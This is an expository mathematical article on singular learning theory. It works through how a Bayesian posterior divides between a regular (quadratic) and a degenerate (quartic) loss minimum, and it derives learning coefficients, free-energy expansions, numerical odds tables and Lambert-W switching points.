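# One- and two-parameter loss functions in which two minima compete for the Bayesian posterior

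## How a posterior weighs two minima of a loss

Bayesian statistics starts with a model that has adjustable parameters and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter values before any data arrive. The data shift probability toward the values that predicted them well, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. In textbook models a single parameter value fits best, and with enough data the posterior shrinks to a narrow bell curve around it. In neural networks, mixtures of distributions and many other common models, the loss, which measures how badly each parameter value fits the data, can have several separate minima, some sharp and some flat.

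According to singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology has developed since the late 1990s, most of the posterior probability for large n collects around the low point where nL + λ log n is smallest. Here n is the number of observations, L is the loss at the low point, and λ is a number that gets smaller as the bottom gets flatter. The rule has also drawn interest in AI safety. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians to work on which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. *Patterning* (2026) identifies λ as the deciding factor for a Bayesian learner when the candidates have equal loss.

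We can't compute the integrals behind the rule exactly for a large network, but for a loss with one or two parameters we can do them by hand or with a few lines of code and compare the exact answer with the rule's.

### The loss, the prior and the posterior

Suppose n observations come independently from a true distribution q(x), and the model gives x the probability p(x|w) when its parameter has the value w. The expected loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution (log is the natural logarithm throughout). Let w₀ be a parameter value where L is smallest, and measure the loss from there:

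K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀)

K is zero at the best parameter values and positive elsewhere. The worked examples define K directly as a function of one or two parameters, called a loss potential, but it is easy to find models that give such functions. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model is normal with mean w and variance 1, then K(w) = w²/2. If the model's mean is w² instead, then K(w) = w⁴/2, which is much flatter around its minimum because a small change in w near 0 hardly moves the mean.

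The posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)), where φ is the prior density and L_n(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the n observations actually drawn. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, splits L_n(w) into L_n(w₀), which is the same for every w and so cancels, and a remainder K_n(w) whose average over all possible data sets is K(w). For now K takes the place of K_n, so that

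posterior density at w ∝ φ(w) exp(−nK(w))

Real samples scatter around this mean, which matters most when two minima have nearly equal loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) often make the same substitution at the minima they compare in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

Because n is in the exponent, more data magnify the effect of any difference in loss. At a parameter value with K = 0.01, the exponential factor divides the prior density by 2.7 when n = 100 and by about 22,000 when n = 1,000.

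### Phases, free energy and posterior odds

A continuous distribution gives every single point probability zero, so the useful comparison is between regions. Cut the parameter space into pieces with one minimum in each. Chen and colleagues call such pieces phases, "rather loosely" by their own account. The posterior probability of phase A is proportional to

Z_A = ∫_A φ(w) exp(−nK(w)) dw

and its local free energy is F_A = −log Z_A. The same integral over the whole parameter space gives the free energy of the model, which statisticians also know as minus the log marginal likelihood. For two phases A and B, the posterior odds follow in one step:

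P(A) / P(B) = Z_A / Z_B = exp(F_B − F_A)

The phase with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. A free energy difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 4.6 gives about 100 to 1. If the two free energies cross as n grows, the odds are even at the crossing, and the sample size there is called the switching point n_c. Adding a constant to K over the whole parameter space raises both free energies equally, so the odds don't change.

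With two phases the free energy of the whole model is −log(exp(−F_A) + exp(−F_B)). Chen and colleagues replace such sums by the smallest of the local free energies. For two phases the replacement is wrong by at most log 2, about 0.69, and the error reaches that size exactly at the switching point. (They also rescale the prior inside each phase so that it totals 1, and carry the logarithm of the phase's prior probability as a separate term. Here that term stays inside F_A.)

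### The integral for one parameter

Near an isolated minimum at w = 0, a loss with one parameter is approximately b w^(2k), where k is a positive whole number and b > 0 sets the steepness. The minimum is regular if k = 1, so that the loss grows quadratically, and degenerate if k is 2 or more. If the prior density is close to φ(0) over the narrow range of w that contributes most of the minimum's posterior weight, that weight is approximately proportional to φ(0) times the integral of exp(−n b w^(2k)) over the real line.

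The integrand is symmetric, so the integral is twice its value from 0 to infinity. Substitute t = n b w^(2k), which gives

w = (t/(bn))^(1/(2k)) and dw = (1/(2k)) (bn)^(−1/(2k)) t^(1/(2k) − 1) dt

All the dependence on n and b now stands outside the integral. What remains inside is ∫ exp(−t) t^(1/(2k) − 1) dt from 0 to infinity, which is the definition of the Gamma function at 1/(2k). Since xΓ(x) = Γ(1 + x), the result is

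∫ exp(−n b w^(2k)) dw = 2 Γ(1 + 1/(2k)) (bn)^(−1/(2k))

Lin, in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, does the half-line version by the same substitution. Multiplying by φ(0) and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy of the phase:

F = (1/(2k)) log n + (1/(2k)) log b − log(2Γ(1 + 1/(2k))) − log φ(0)

Only the first term grows with n, and its coefficient is the learning coefficient, λ = 1/(2k). The other three add up to the constant term of the phase. Here are the first three cases with b = 1.

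| Loss | λ | Integral over the line | Value at n = 100 | Value at n = 10,000 | −log(2Γ(1 + λ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1.772 n^(−1/2) | 0.177 | 0.0177 | −0.572 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1.813 n^(−1/4) | 0.573 | 0.181 | −0.595 |
| w⁶ | 1/6 | 1.855 n^(−1/6) | 0.861 | 0.400 | −0.618 |

A hundredfold increase in data divides the quadratic integral by 10, the quartic by 3.2 and the sixth-power one by 2.2. The Gamma factor is nearly the same in every row, so any difference between the constant terms of two phases comes almost entirely from the steepness and the prior. For instance, making the well 16 times steeper halves the quartic integral and quarters the quadratic one, at every n.

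The values of b and φ(0) both depend on the units of w, so only their combined contribution to the free energy is meaningful. If we substitute w = cu for some c > 0, then b becomes b c^(2k), which adds log c to the free energy, and the prior density at the minimum becomes cφ(0), which subtracts log c.

A phase covers only part of the line, so using infinite limits in its integral needs justification. For w⁴ with b = 1, the region |w| > 1 contributes about 7 per cent of the integral at n = 1 and about two millionths at n = 10. The exact position of the cut between two phases is therefore unimportant once n times the loss at the cut is large. This argument fails when the barrier between two minima is low, but then treating them as two phases is also doubtful.

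The calculation also assumed φ(0) > 0. Lin's version has an extra factor w^τ in the integrand, which changes the exponent of n to −(τ + 1)/(2k), so a prior that vanishes like |w|^τ at the minimum raises λ. For example, Jeffreys' prior, a standard prior based on the model's sensitivity to its parameter, is proportional to |w| for the bell curve centred at w². With that prior λ is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the same as for a regular minimum, so flatness gives no advantage. More generally, Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, states that Jeffreys' prior is zero at the singularities and that λ for a singular model with d parameters is then at least d/2.

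### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinking volume

With more than one parameter the loss need not look like a single power, and reading λ off an exponent no longer works. The general definition uses volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameter values with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity. Watanabe's 2022 review also writes λ as the limit of log V(ε) / log ε and reads it as a generalised dimension of the set where K = 0.

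For b w^(2k) the set K < ε is the interval of half-width (ε/b)^(1/(2k)), so V(ε) is about 2φ(0)(ε/b)^(1/(2k)). That gives λ = 1/(2k) again, with m = 1. The agreement is no accident. For any K,

∫ φ(w) exp(−nK(w)) dw = n ∫₀^∞ exp(−nε) V(ε) dε

because exp(−nK) equals n times the integral of exp(−nε) from ε = K upwards. The factor exp(−nε) suppresses everything beyond a few multiples of 1/n. When V(ε) = c ε^λ exactly, the right-hand side is Γ(1 + λ) V(1/n), and Γ(1 + λ) lies between 0.88 and 1 for any λ up to 1. So the free energy of a phase is, nearly enough, minus the log of the prior probability that a parameter value lies in the phase and has loss below 1/n. Posterior odds between two minima at the same level compare how much room each one offers at that tolerance.

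Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate the volume interpretation of λ with two losses in two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², the area with loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, it shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. They also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter with loss below ε each time ε is halved, once ε is small. One extra bit is therefore enough to halve ε once for the first loss and four times for the second.

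Two rules in Watanabe's 2022 review cover many small cases. If K is a sum of losses that involve separate parameters, their coefficients add. If K is a product of such losses, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. So w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4, as in the picture. A tie for the smallest coefficient in a product raises m. For example, both parameters in w₁²w₂² give 1/2, so m = 2. A regular minimum with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1.

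Losses that mix their parameters are harder to analyze. The general method relies on Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities, which says that a suitable change of variables turns any analytic K into a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) on each of finitely many patches. The change of variables contributes a factor |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| to the integral, much like Lin's w^τ. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it on one patch. Watanabe's 2012 paper works through (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, the loss of a small neural network with three parameters. The calculation uses four patches and gives λ = 3/4, half of the 3/2 that a regular model with three parameters would have. A loss with one parameter doesn't require this method, because an analytic loss that is not zero everywhere behaves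 like some b w^(2k) near each interior minimum. With a positive prior, λ can therefore only be 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, and m is always 1.

A small λ means that a solution is easy for a particular model to hit, but not necessarily that the solution is simple in any wider sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. When f₁ is the truth, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. When f₂ is the truth, the output near w = 0 differs from f₂ by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is far simpler than the identity function, but only because of how the parameter enters the model.

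### Watanabe's expansion

Watanabe's 2012 paper states the general result for the free energy F_n of a whole model, computed from real data:

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

The remainder R_n is random, and as n grows it converges in distribution to a nonconstant random variable. For a regular model, the first two terms reduce to the Bayesian information criterion, with its penalty of (d/2) log n for d parameters. Here K replaces the random loss, so R_n becomes a constant plus a term that vanishes as n grows. For K = w^(2k), setting the random term to zero in the explicit formula of the 2022 review gives −log(2Γ(1 + 1/(2k))) − log φ(0), the constant found above.

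The 2012 paper lists the conditions for the result:

- The parameters fill a closed and bounded region with an analytic boundary.
- The prior density is a nonnegative analytic function times a smooth positive one.
- The log density ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w) is analytic in w, meaning that a power series represents it locally.
- Near the best parameter values, the mean of f over the true distribution is at least some fixed multiple of the mean of f².

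The version in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) requires only that the log density ratio be analytic and that the parameter set and the prior meet mild conditions. The bounded region matters because, as Lin shows, even exp(−nxy) has no finite integral over the whole quadrant of positive x and y.

The fourth condition, relatively finite variance, is more restrictive. It holds if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly or if the minimum is regular. Otherwise it fails in general, and Watanabe warns in his 2022 review that the free energy then behaves differently. For example, it fails when two optimal parameter values give different predictions, which can happen when two minima compete at equal loss. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. The condition is not needed when K replaces the random loss, which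 makes worked examples easier but is also a reason to interpret them cautiously.

### Comparing two phases with the expansion

To compare minima inside one model, apply the same formula to each phase by itself. For a phase A whose lowest loss lies at w_A,

F_A ≈ nL(w_A) + λ_A log n − (m_A − 1) log log n + c_A

where λ_A and m_A come from the volume near w_A alone and c_A is the constant term. Lau and colleagues derive this for a small ball around a minimum. They require the prior to be positive there, and w_A to be at least as degenerate as any other point in the ball with the same loss. Subtracting two such formulas gives the log of the posterior odds of A over B:

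n(L(w_B) − L(w_A)) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n − (m_B − m_A) log log n + (c_B − c_A)

For large enough n, the posterior favors the minimum with the lower loss, because the first term grows faster than the log n term. If the losses are equal, it favors the minimum with the smaller λ. Watanabe calls this internal model selection. The posterior trades off fit against λ within a single model, much as a statistician might trade off fit against parameter count when choosing between models.

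"In the end" is the weak spot. The expansion is asymptotic: it describes the limit of large n and gives no sample size from which it can be trusted. A switching point, however, is by definition a finite n. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension, and their own experiment shows how much rides on the terms that people usually drop. They study a small network that squeezes six inputs through two hidden units. Its low-loss solutions arrange the weight vectors as the corners of regular polygons. The pentagon has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Adding a difference of 2.75 between the constant terms, they solve

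0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

and get a switching point of n = 601. Samples from the posterior show the switch between 600 and 700. Without the constant the same equation gives about 445.

That is encouraging for the formula, but less decisive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood. They estimate these terms from the prior density alone, leaving out the steepness of the wells, although both contribute to the constant in the one-parameter integral. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites this work as verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, and describes the link to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent as conjectural.

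### What small losses add

The logarithm grows so slowly that the constants still matter at any realistic sample size. If two minima have equal loss and their learning coefficients differ by 1/4, the λ term contributes 1.2 to the free energy gap at n = 100, 2.3 at n = 10,000 and 3.5 at n = 1,000,000. A tenfold difference in prior density between the two minima also contributes 2.3. Log log n rises only from 1.5 to 2.6 between n = 100 and n = 1,000,000, so it is hard to distinguish from a constant over a finite range of sample sizes.

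With one or two parameters, the constant can be calculated from the Gamma function, the steepness and the prior, and numerical integration gives the exact free energy to compare with the formula. The remaining error vanishes as n grows, but it shrinks more slowly at degenerate minima, which are the ones the theory was built for. Suppose each well gains the next even power, so that the losses are w² + w⁴ and w⁴ + w⁶. Near the quadratic minimum the relevant w is of size n^(−1/2), so the added term n w⁴ is of size 1/n. Near the quartic minimum the relevant w is of size n^(−1/4), so the added term n w⁶ is of size n^(−1/2). The leading formula overstates the quadratic integral by about 0.7 per cent at n = 100 and by less than 0.01 per cent at n = 10,000. It overstates the quartic integral by about 2 per cent and 0.25 per cent at the same values of n.

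## Two minima with equal loss, one quadratic and one quartic

In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (2023), part of a series of posts called *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Liam Carroll sets a regular minimum against a degenerate one at exactly the same loss. His example has one parameter w between −2 and 2, a uniform prior (density 1/4), and the loss potential

K(w) = (w+1)²(w−1)⁴

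K is zero at w = −1 and w = 1 and positive everywhere else. Between the two minima it peaks at w = −1/3, where it equals (32/27)², about 1.40. This peak is the natural place to cut the interval into two phases.

This loss arises when the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean √2 (w+1)(w−1)². The expected loss is half the squared mean, which is K. Both w = −1 and w = 1 give a mean of 0, so the two minima make the same predictions and differ only in how the loss rises around them.

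### The expansion at each minimum

Substituting w = −1 + u near the left minimum gives K = u²(2 − u)⁴, which is approximately 16u² for small u. Substituting w = 1 + v near the right minimum gives K = v⁴(2 + v)², which is approximately 4v⁴ for small v. The left minimum is regular with λ = 1/2, and the right one is degenerate with λ = 1/4.

The one-parameter integral now gives the weight of each phase, with b = 16 and k = 1 on the left and b = 4 and k = 2 on the right:

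Z(left) ≈ (1/4) √π (16n)^(−1/2) = (1/4) × 0.443 n^(−1/2)

Z(right) ≈ (1/4) 2Γ(5/4) (4n)^(−1/4) = (1/4) × 1.282 n^(−1/4)

The prior density cancels in the ratio, and the posterior odds for the quartic minimum are

Z(right) / Z(left) ≈ 2.89 n^(1/4)

The posterior density has the same height at w = −1 and w = 1 for every n, because K is zero and the prior is 1/4 at both points. The quartic minimum gets more probability only because its peak is wider. At n = 10,000 the standard deviation of w is about 0.0018 within the quadratic phase and about 0.041 within the quartic phase.

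The odds favor the quartic minimum at every n ≥ 1, so the posterior never switches from one minimum to the other. The odds grow very slowly. Doubling them takes 16 times as much data, and multiplying them by ten takes 10,000 times as much. The quadratic minimum's share falls below one in a thousand only after about 14 billion observations.

### A check by numerical integration

Integrating exp(−nK) numerically on each side of w = −1/3 gives the odds without any expansion.

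| n | Odds from 2.89 n^(1/4) | Odds by numerical integration | Posterior share of the quadratic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 2.77 | 26.5% |
| 10 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 9.15 | 9.21 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 16.27 | 16.31 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 28.93 | 28.95 | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.48 | 91.49 | 1.1% |

The leading-order formula is within about 4 per cent at a single observation and about 1 per cent at ten, which is surprisingly accurate for an asymptotic formula. The agreement at n = 1 is partly luck. The posterior density at the cut is still a quarter of its peak height, so the two phases overlap and the odds depend on where we divide them. Moving the cut from −1/3 to 0 lowers the odds from 2.77 to 2.19 at n = 1 but makes no visible difference at n = 10.

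From n = 10 onward, the true odds are slightly higher than the formula gives because the quartic well is asymmetric. Its exact loss is 4v⁴(1 + v/2)², which is lower than 4v⁴ on the side facing the other minimum and higher on the outer side. The posterior mass gained on the inner side exceeds the mass lost on the outer side. Including the next term of the expansion multiplies the odds by about 1 + 0.079/√n. The correction for the quadratic well is of order 1/n and soon becomes negligible.

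Without any data, the odds are 1.4 in favor of the quartic minimum, the ratio of the lengths of the two phases (7/3 to 5/3). Every value in the table favors it more strongly.

The quadratic minimum's remaining share also raises the average loss. Within one phase, Z is proportional to n^(−λ), so the posterior average of K there is −d(log Z)/dn = λ/n. Over both phases, n times the average loss is about 1/4 plus a quarter of the quadratic share. This total is roughly 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.26 at n = 10,000, and it approaches 0.25 as n grows. Levine gives the same λ/n for the expected prediction error of a Bayesian learner, so the posterior is slowly moving toward the minimum that predicts new data better.

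### What the exponent and the prefactor contribute

The number 2.89 n^(1/4) combines two effects. The exponent is the difference between the learning coefficients, 1/2 − 1/4. The prefactor has nothing to do with λ except through the Gamma functions, which barely matter:

2.89 = [2Γ(5/4) / √π] × [16^(1/2) / 4^(1/4)] = 1.023 × 2.828

Nearly all of it comes from the steepness of the two wells. In terms of free energy, the quartic phase is ahead by

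(1/4) log n + 1.06

The constant 1.06 is larger than the λ term until n reaches 2.89⁴, about 70. At n = 100 the λ term is 1.15, almost equal to the constant, and even at n = 10,000 the constant accounts for nearly a third of the gap.

The rule in *Patterning* that λ decides between solutions of equal loss is correct in the limit. In this example at n = 100, however, the λ term alone would give odds of 3.2 to 1 and leave the quadratic minimum with 24 per cent of the posterior, when it actually has 9.8 per cent. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to program synthesis, more cautiously describes the learning coefficient as a starting point and expects some of the lower-order terms to play a significant role.

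In Carroll's example the constant favors the minimum with the smaller λ, so leaving it out changes the odds but not the winner. The constant could easily favor the other minimum instead. If the prior density at w = −1 is ten times the density at w = 1, and the prior varies smoothly around both, the odds for the quartic minimum become 0.289 n^(1/4), and the quadratic minimum is ahead until n is about 143. With a hundredfold difference in prior density, it stays ahead until n is about 1.4 million. So two minima of equal loss can have a switching point if the constants favor the regular one.

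The prior does this through the constant term. It enters nowhere else unless it changes λ, as *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* says that such terms can play a significant role at low n, but leaves them out of its analysis. When a reader asked which priors are sensible, Carroll replied that the prior doesn't matter in singular learning theory, beyond some regularity conditions, because it is irrelevant as n goes to infinity. Both statements are true, but the "low n" at which these terms matter can be as large as a million.

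The odds are less sensitive to steepness than to the prior. The quartic well would have to be 10,000 times steeper to cut its odds by a factor of ten.

Moving the minima closer together doesn't produce a switch either, even though it changes both steepnesses. For minima a distance D apart, with K again the product of a squared factor and a fourth-power factor, the steepness is D⁴ at the quadratic minimum and D² at the quartic one. The odds are then 1.023 (nD⁶)^(1/4). The barrier height is proportional to D⁶, so n times the barrier height also depends only on nD⁶. The formula gives even odds at nD⁶ ≈ 0.9, where n times the barrier height is only 0.02. The posterior density is then practically flat between the minima, so it makes no sense to speak of two phases.

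### The limit theorem behind the example

Mathematicians who study Laplace's method, which approximates an integral using only the region where the integrand is largest, have proved in general that all the probability concentrates at the more degenerate minimum. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, considers densities proportional to exp(−f(x)/t) as t shrinks to zero. Such a density is the posterior under a uniform prior when t = 1/n and f = K.

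The theorem, which Bras takes from Athreya and Hwang (2010), rescales f around each minimum x*. In one dimension, it uses the exponent α for which f(x* + t^α h)/t converges to a non-constant function g(h). This exponent is α = 1/m, where m is the order of the first nonzero derivative of f at x*. In Carroll's example, α = 1/2 and g(h) = 16h² at w = −1, and α = 1/4 and g(h) = 4h⁴ at w = 1. These exponents are the two learning coefficients. With several parameters, the theorem adds up one exponent per coordinate, and in the limit only the minima with the smallest sum keep any probability.

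If several minima tie for the smallest exponent sum, they share the probability in proportion to the integrals of exp(−g). Steepness therefore affects the limiting split only between minima with the same exponent sum. Suppose the minimum at w = 1 were quadratic, with K ≈ 4v² nearby. The two integrals would be √π/4 and √π/2, and as data accumulated the posterior would settle at one third on the left and two thirds on the right. Bras credits Hwang with this rule for quadratic minima, where the weights are proportional to one over the square root of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. *Laplace's Method Revisited* (Hwang, 1980) also treats minima that form smooth curves or surfaces, where the limiting distribution lies on the pieces of highest dimension.

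The theorem describes the posterior only in the limit of large n. In Carroll's example, the limiting distribution puts all its mass at w = 1, but the other minimum's share shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so that distribution still describes the posterior poorly at n = 100.

### Carroll's plots and his warning

Carroll computed the weight of each phase numerically rather than from the formula and animated the result as n grows. The upper plot shows the posterior density with a shaded region around each minimum, and the quartic region holds more probability at every n. The lower plot shows the local free energy of each region, which is always lower for the quartic one. Both plots agree with the table.

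Carroll measures probability in a window of some radius δ around each minimum instead of cutting the interval in two, and argues that the radius doesn't matter if it is small. One reader objected that a large enough region always has more probability. Carroll answered that a rigorous comparison would use regions of the same size, but that size stops being relevant once the regions are small and sit around different singularities. The calculated odds support this for moderate n. With windows of radius 0.5, the quartic phase loses about 3 per cent of its weight at n = 10, and the odds drop from 5.20 to about 5.06. At n = 100 the loss is negligible. A very small radius would affect the odds until n is much larger, because the quartic peak narrows only as n^(−1/4).

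Carroll tells readers, "Don't take it too literally, but do take it seriously," because the example hides much of the detail in the lower-order terms of the free energy and replaces the random loss from a real sample with its average K. In a second example, he raises the quartic minimum slightly and the posterior does switch. He adds in a footnote there that formulas keeping only the loss and λ log n are inadequate at low n. For the equal-loss example, they give even odds at n = 1, where the true odds are 2.77. Including the constants removes most of that error.

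### Two kinds of equal loss

Replacing the random loss with K is fairly harmless in this example because w = −1 and w = 1 give the same distribution, so every sample fits both equally well. Sampling noise still distorts the shape of each well and so multiplies the odds by a random factor, but this factor does not grow with n, and the n^(1/4) factor eventually dominates it.

Two minima can also have equal expected loss but make different predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, give an example in which the true curve rises, stays flat and falls again, symmetrically around zero. The model is a single S-shaped curve, σ(ax + b), which can rise or fall but not both. The best fits are a = 5.13 and a = −5.13, both with b = 7.71. The first fits only the rising slope, and the second only the falling one.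 Their expected losses are equal, but on any sample one will fit slightly better by chance.

The chance difference in total loss is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size grows like √n, much faster than log n. Nagayasu and Watanabe show that the average free energy then contains a term −μ√n, with μ ≥ 0, because the posterior gathers around whichever minimum fits the sample best. The coefficient of log n is the average of the minima's learning coefficients λ, weighted by each minimum's probability of fitting the sample best. A minimum with a small λ has no systematic advantage in the limit.

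Suppose the log density ratio between the two predictions has a standard deviation of 0.1 per observation. At n = 10,000, the log posterior odds then vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 10, while a difference of 1/4 in λ contributes 2.3.

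## A quartic minimum with a slightly higher loss than a quadratic one

When the two losses were equal, the quartic minimum in Carroll's example had more posterior weight than the quadratic one at every sample size, and only a prior that favored the quadratic minimum could delay this. If the quartic minimum instead has a slightly higher loss, C rather than 0, its weight gains a factor exp(−nC), which shrinks exponentially, while its advantage in width grows only like n^(1/4). The quadratic minimum therefore has more weight once n is large enough. The remaining questions are when that happens, how much of the posterior the quartic minimum holds before then, and whether it ever holds the larger share.

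Exact power laws keep the arithmetic clean, so let the loss potential be the lower of two curves,

K(w) = min{ a(w+1)², C + b(w−1)⁴ }

with a uniform prior on the interval from −3 to 3. The left well has loss 0 at w = −1 and λ = 1/2. The right well has loss C at w = 1 and λ = 1/4. If a = b = 1 and C is small, the curves cross close to w = 0, where K is about 1, and that is where we cut the interval into two phases. K has a kink at the crossing, but almost no posterior probability lies there once n reaches 10 or so.

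The one-parameter integral gives the weight of each phase, and the constant C comes out of the quartic integral as a factor. The prior density φ is the same at both minima:

Z(quadratic) ≈ φ √π (an)^(−1/2)

Z(quartic) ≈ φ 2Γ(5/4) (bn)^(−1/4) exp(−nC)

Dividing gives the posterior odds for the quartic well:

odds = 1.023 a^(1/2) b^(−1/4) n^(1/4) exp(−nC)

The formula's only error comes from the tails beyond the cut and the ends of the interval. For a = b = 1 and C = 0.01, it gives odds of 1.01 at n = 1, compared with a true value of about 1.06. At n = 10 the formula and the true value agree to a few parts in a million. If the wells were only approximately quadratic and quartic, there would also be the corrections described earlier, which shrink more slowly as n grows.

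### The odds rise, peak and fall

Here is the formula for a = b = 1 and C = 0.01.

| n | Odds for the quartic well | Its share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 25 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 100 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 122 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 500 | 0.033 | 3% |

The log odds in favour of the quartic well are (1/4) log n − nC plus a constant. Their derivative, 1/(4n) − C, is zero at n = 1/(4C), which is 25 here. The quartic well's share of the posterior peaks there at 64 per cent and falls below half near n = 122.

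The delay occurs because the free energy accumulates the average loss over all sample sizes up to n. As before, the posterior average of the loss within a phase exceeds the phase's minimum loss by λ/n. This average is 1/(2n) for the quadratic phase and C + 1/(4n) for the quartic phase, and the two are equal at n = 1/(4C). The quartic phase has the lower average loss up to 25 observations, so its odds rise until then and fall afterward. Because of this early advantage, the odds do not fall to even until n = 122, when the quartic phase's average loss is 0.0120, about three times the quadratic phase's 0.0041.

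### The switching equation and its solution

The same reasoning applies to any two phases. Let A be the phase with the higher loss and the smaller learning coefficient, and B its rival. Write ΔL for the loss of A minus the loss of B, Δλ for λ_B − λ_A, and c for the constant term of B minus the constant term of A, so that a positive c favors A. If the multiplicities are equal, the log of the odds for A is Δλ log n + c − nΔL, and the odds are even when

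n ΔL = Δλ log n + c

In the example, ΔL = C, Δλ = 1/4 and c = 0.023 + (1/2) log a − (1/4) log b. Chen and colleagues solved this equation numerically for their polygons. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes the posterior as jumping from one neighborhood to another as the sample grows, and warns that such jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

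The equation is old. With c = 0 and v = ΔL/Δλ it becomes log n = vn, and Corless, Gonnet and colleagues (1996), in *On the Lambert W Function*, trace that form to Euler, who solved it with the series

log n = v + (2/2!) v² + (3²/3!) v³ + (4³/4!) v⁴ + …

The series converges for v below 1/e. That bound reappears below as the condition for a switch.

For general c, divide the switching equation by Δλ and exponentiate both sides. The result is

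n = n₀ exp(nΔL/Δλ), where n₀ = exp(−c/Δλ)

The number n₀ has a meaning of its own. It is the sample size at which the odds would be even if the two losses were equal. For instance, the 143 observations that a tenfold prior preference cost the quartic minimum in Carroll's example are an n₀. Now set y = −nΔL/Δλ and rearrange to get

y exp(y) = −n₀ΔL/Δλ

The Lambert W function is by definition the solution of this kind of equation: W(x) is the number y for which y exp(y) = x. Hence

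n = −(Δλ/ΔL) W(−n₀ΔL/Δλ)

W has two real values, W₀ between −1 and 0 and W₋₁ below −1, when its argument lies between −1/e and 0. The odds peak at n = Δλ/ΔL, so the W₀ root lies before the peak, where the odds rise through 1, and the W₋₁ root lies after it, where they fall back through 1. The lower loss therefore takes over at the W₋₁ root, which is the switching point n_c.

For a = b = 1 and C = 0.01, n₀ is 0.914 and the argument of W is −0.0366. The two values of W are −0.038 and −4.898, and multiplying them by −25 gives n = 0.95 and n = 122.4.

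Most numerical software includes W, but Corless and colleagues also give a series for W₋₁ near zero that is good enough by hand. With ℓ = log(Δλ/(n₀ΔL)), its first three terms give

n_c ≈ (Δλ/ΔL) (ℓ + log ℓ + (log ℓ)/ℓ)

In the example, ℓ = 3.31, so the estimate is 25 × (3.31 + 1.20 + 0.36), or about 122. Dividing the gap ΔL by ten multiplies the switching point n_c by more than ten, because ℓ also grows.

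### Why the lower root usually means nothing

The lower root would be a second switch, at which the quartic phase overtakes the quadratic one in posterior mass. It always lies between n₀ and about 2.7 n₀. Substituting n = s n₀ turns the equation into s = exp(s n₀ΔL/Δλ), whose smaller solution is at least 1 and reaches its maximum of e when the two roots meet.

If c = 0 then n₀ = 1, and the lower root lies between one and three observations, where the expansion is unreliable. As n goes to zero, the odds given by the formula go to zero like n^(1/4), whereas the true odds approach the ratio of the two phases' prior probabilities, which is about 1 in this example. At small nonzero n, the true odds depend on where the prior ends and where we cut the interval, and neither appears in the formula. A positive c lowers the lower root, and once c is greater than Δλ the root always lies below one observation.

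A strongly negative c puts the lower root at a meaningful sample size. With a = b = 1, making the prior density near w = −1 ten times the density near w = 1 subtracts 2.3 from c and raises n₀ from 0.914 to about 9,140. For C = 0.000001, the roots are about 9,500 and 1.22 million, and the wells are clearly separated at both. The posterior favors the quadratic minimum up to the lower root because of its higher prior density, the quartic minimum between the roots because of its greater width, and the quadratic minimum beyond the upper root because of its lower loss. The quartic minimum's posterior share peaks at 64 per cent, at n = 250,000.

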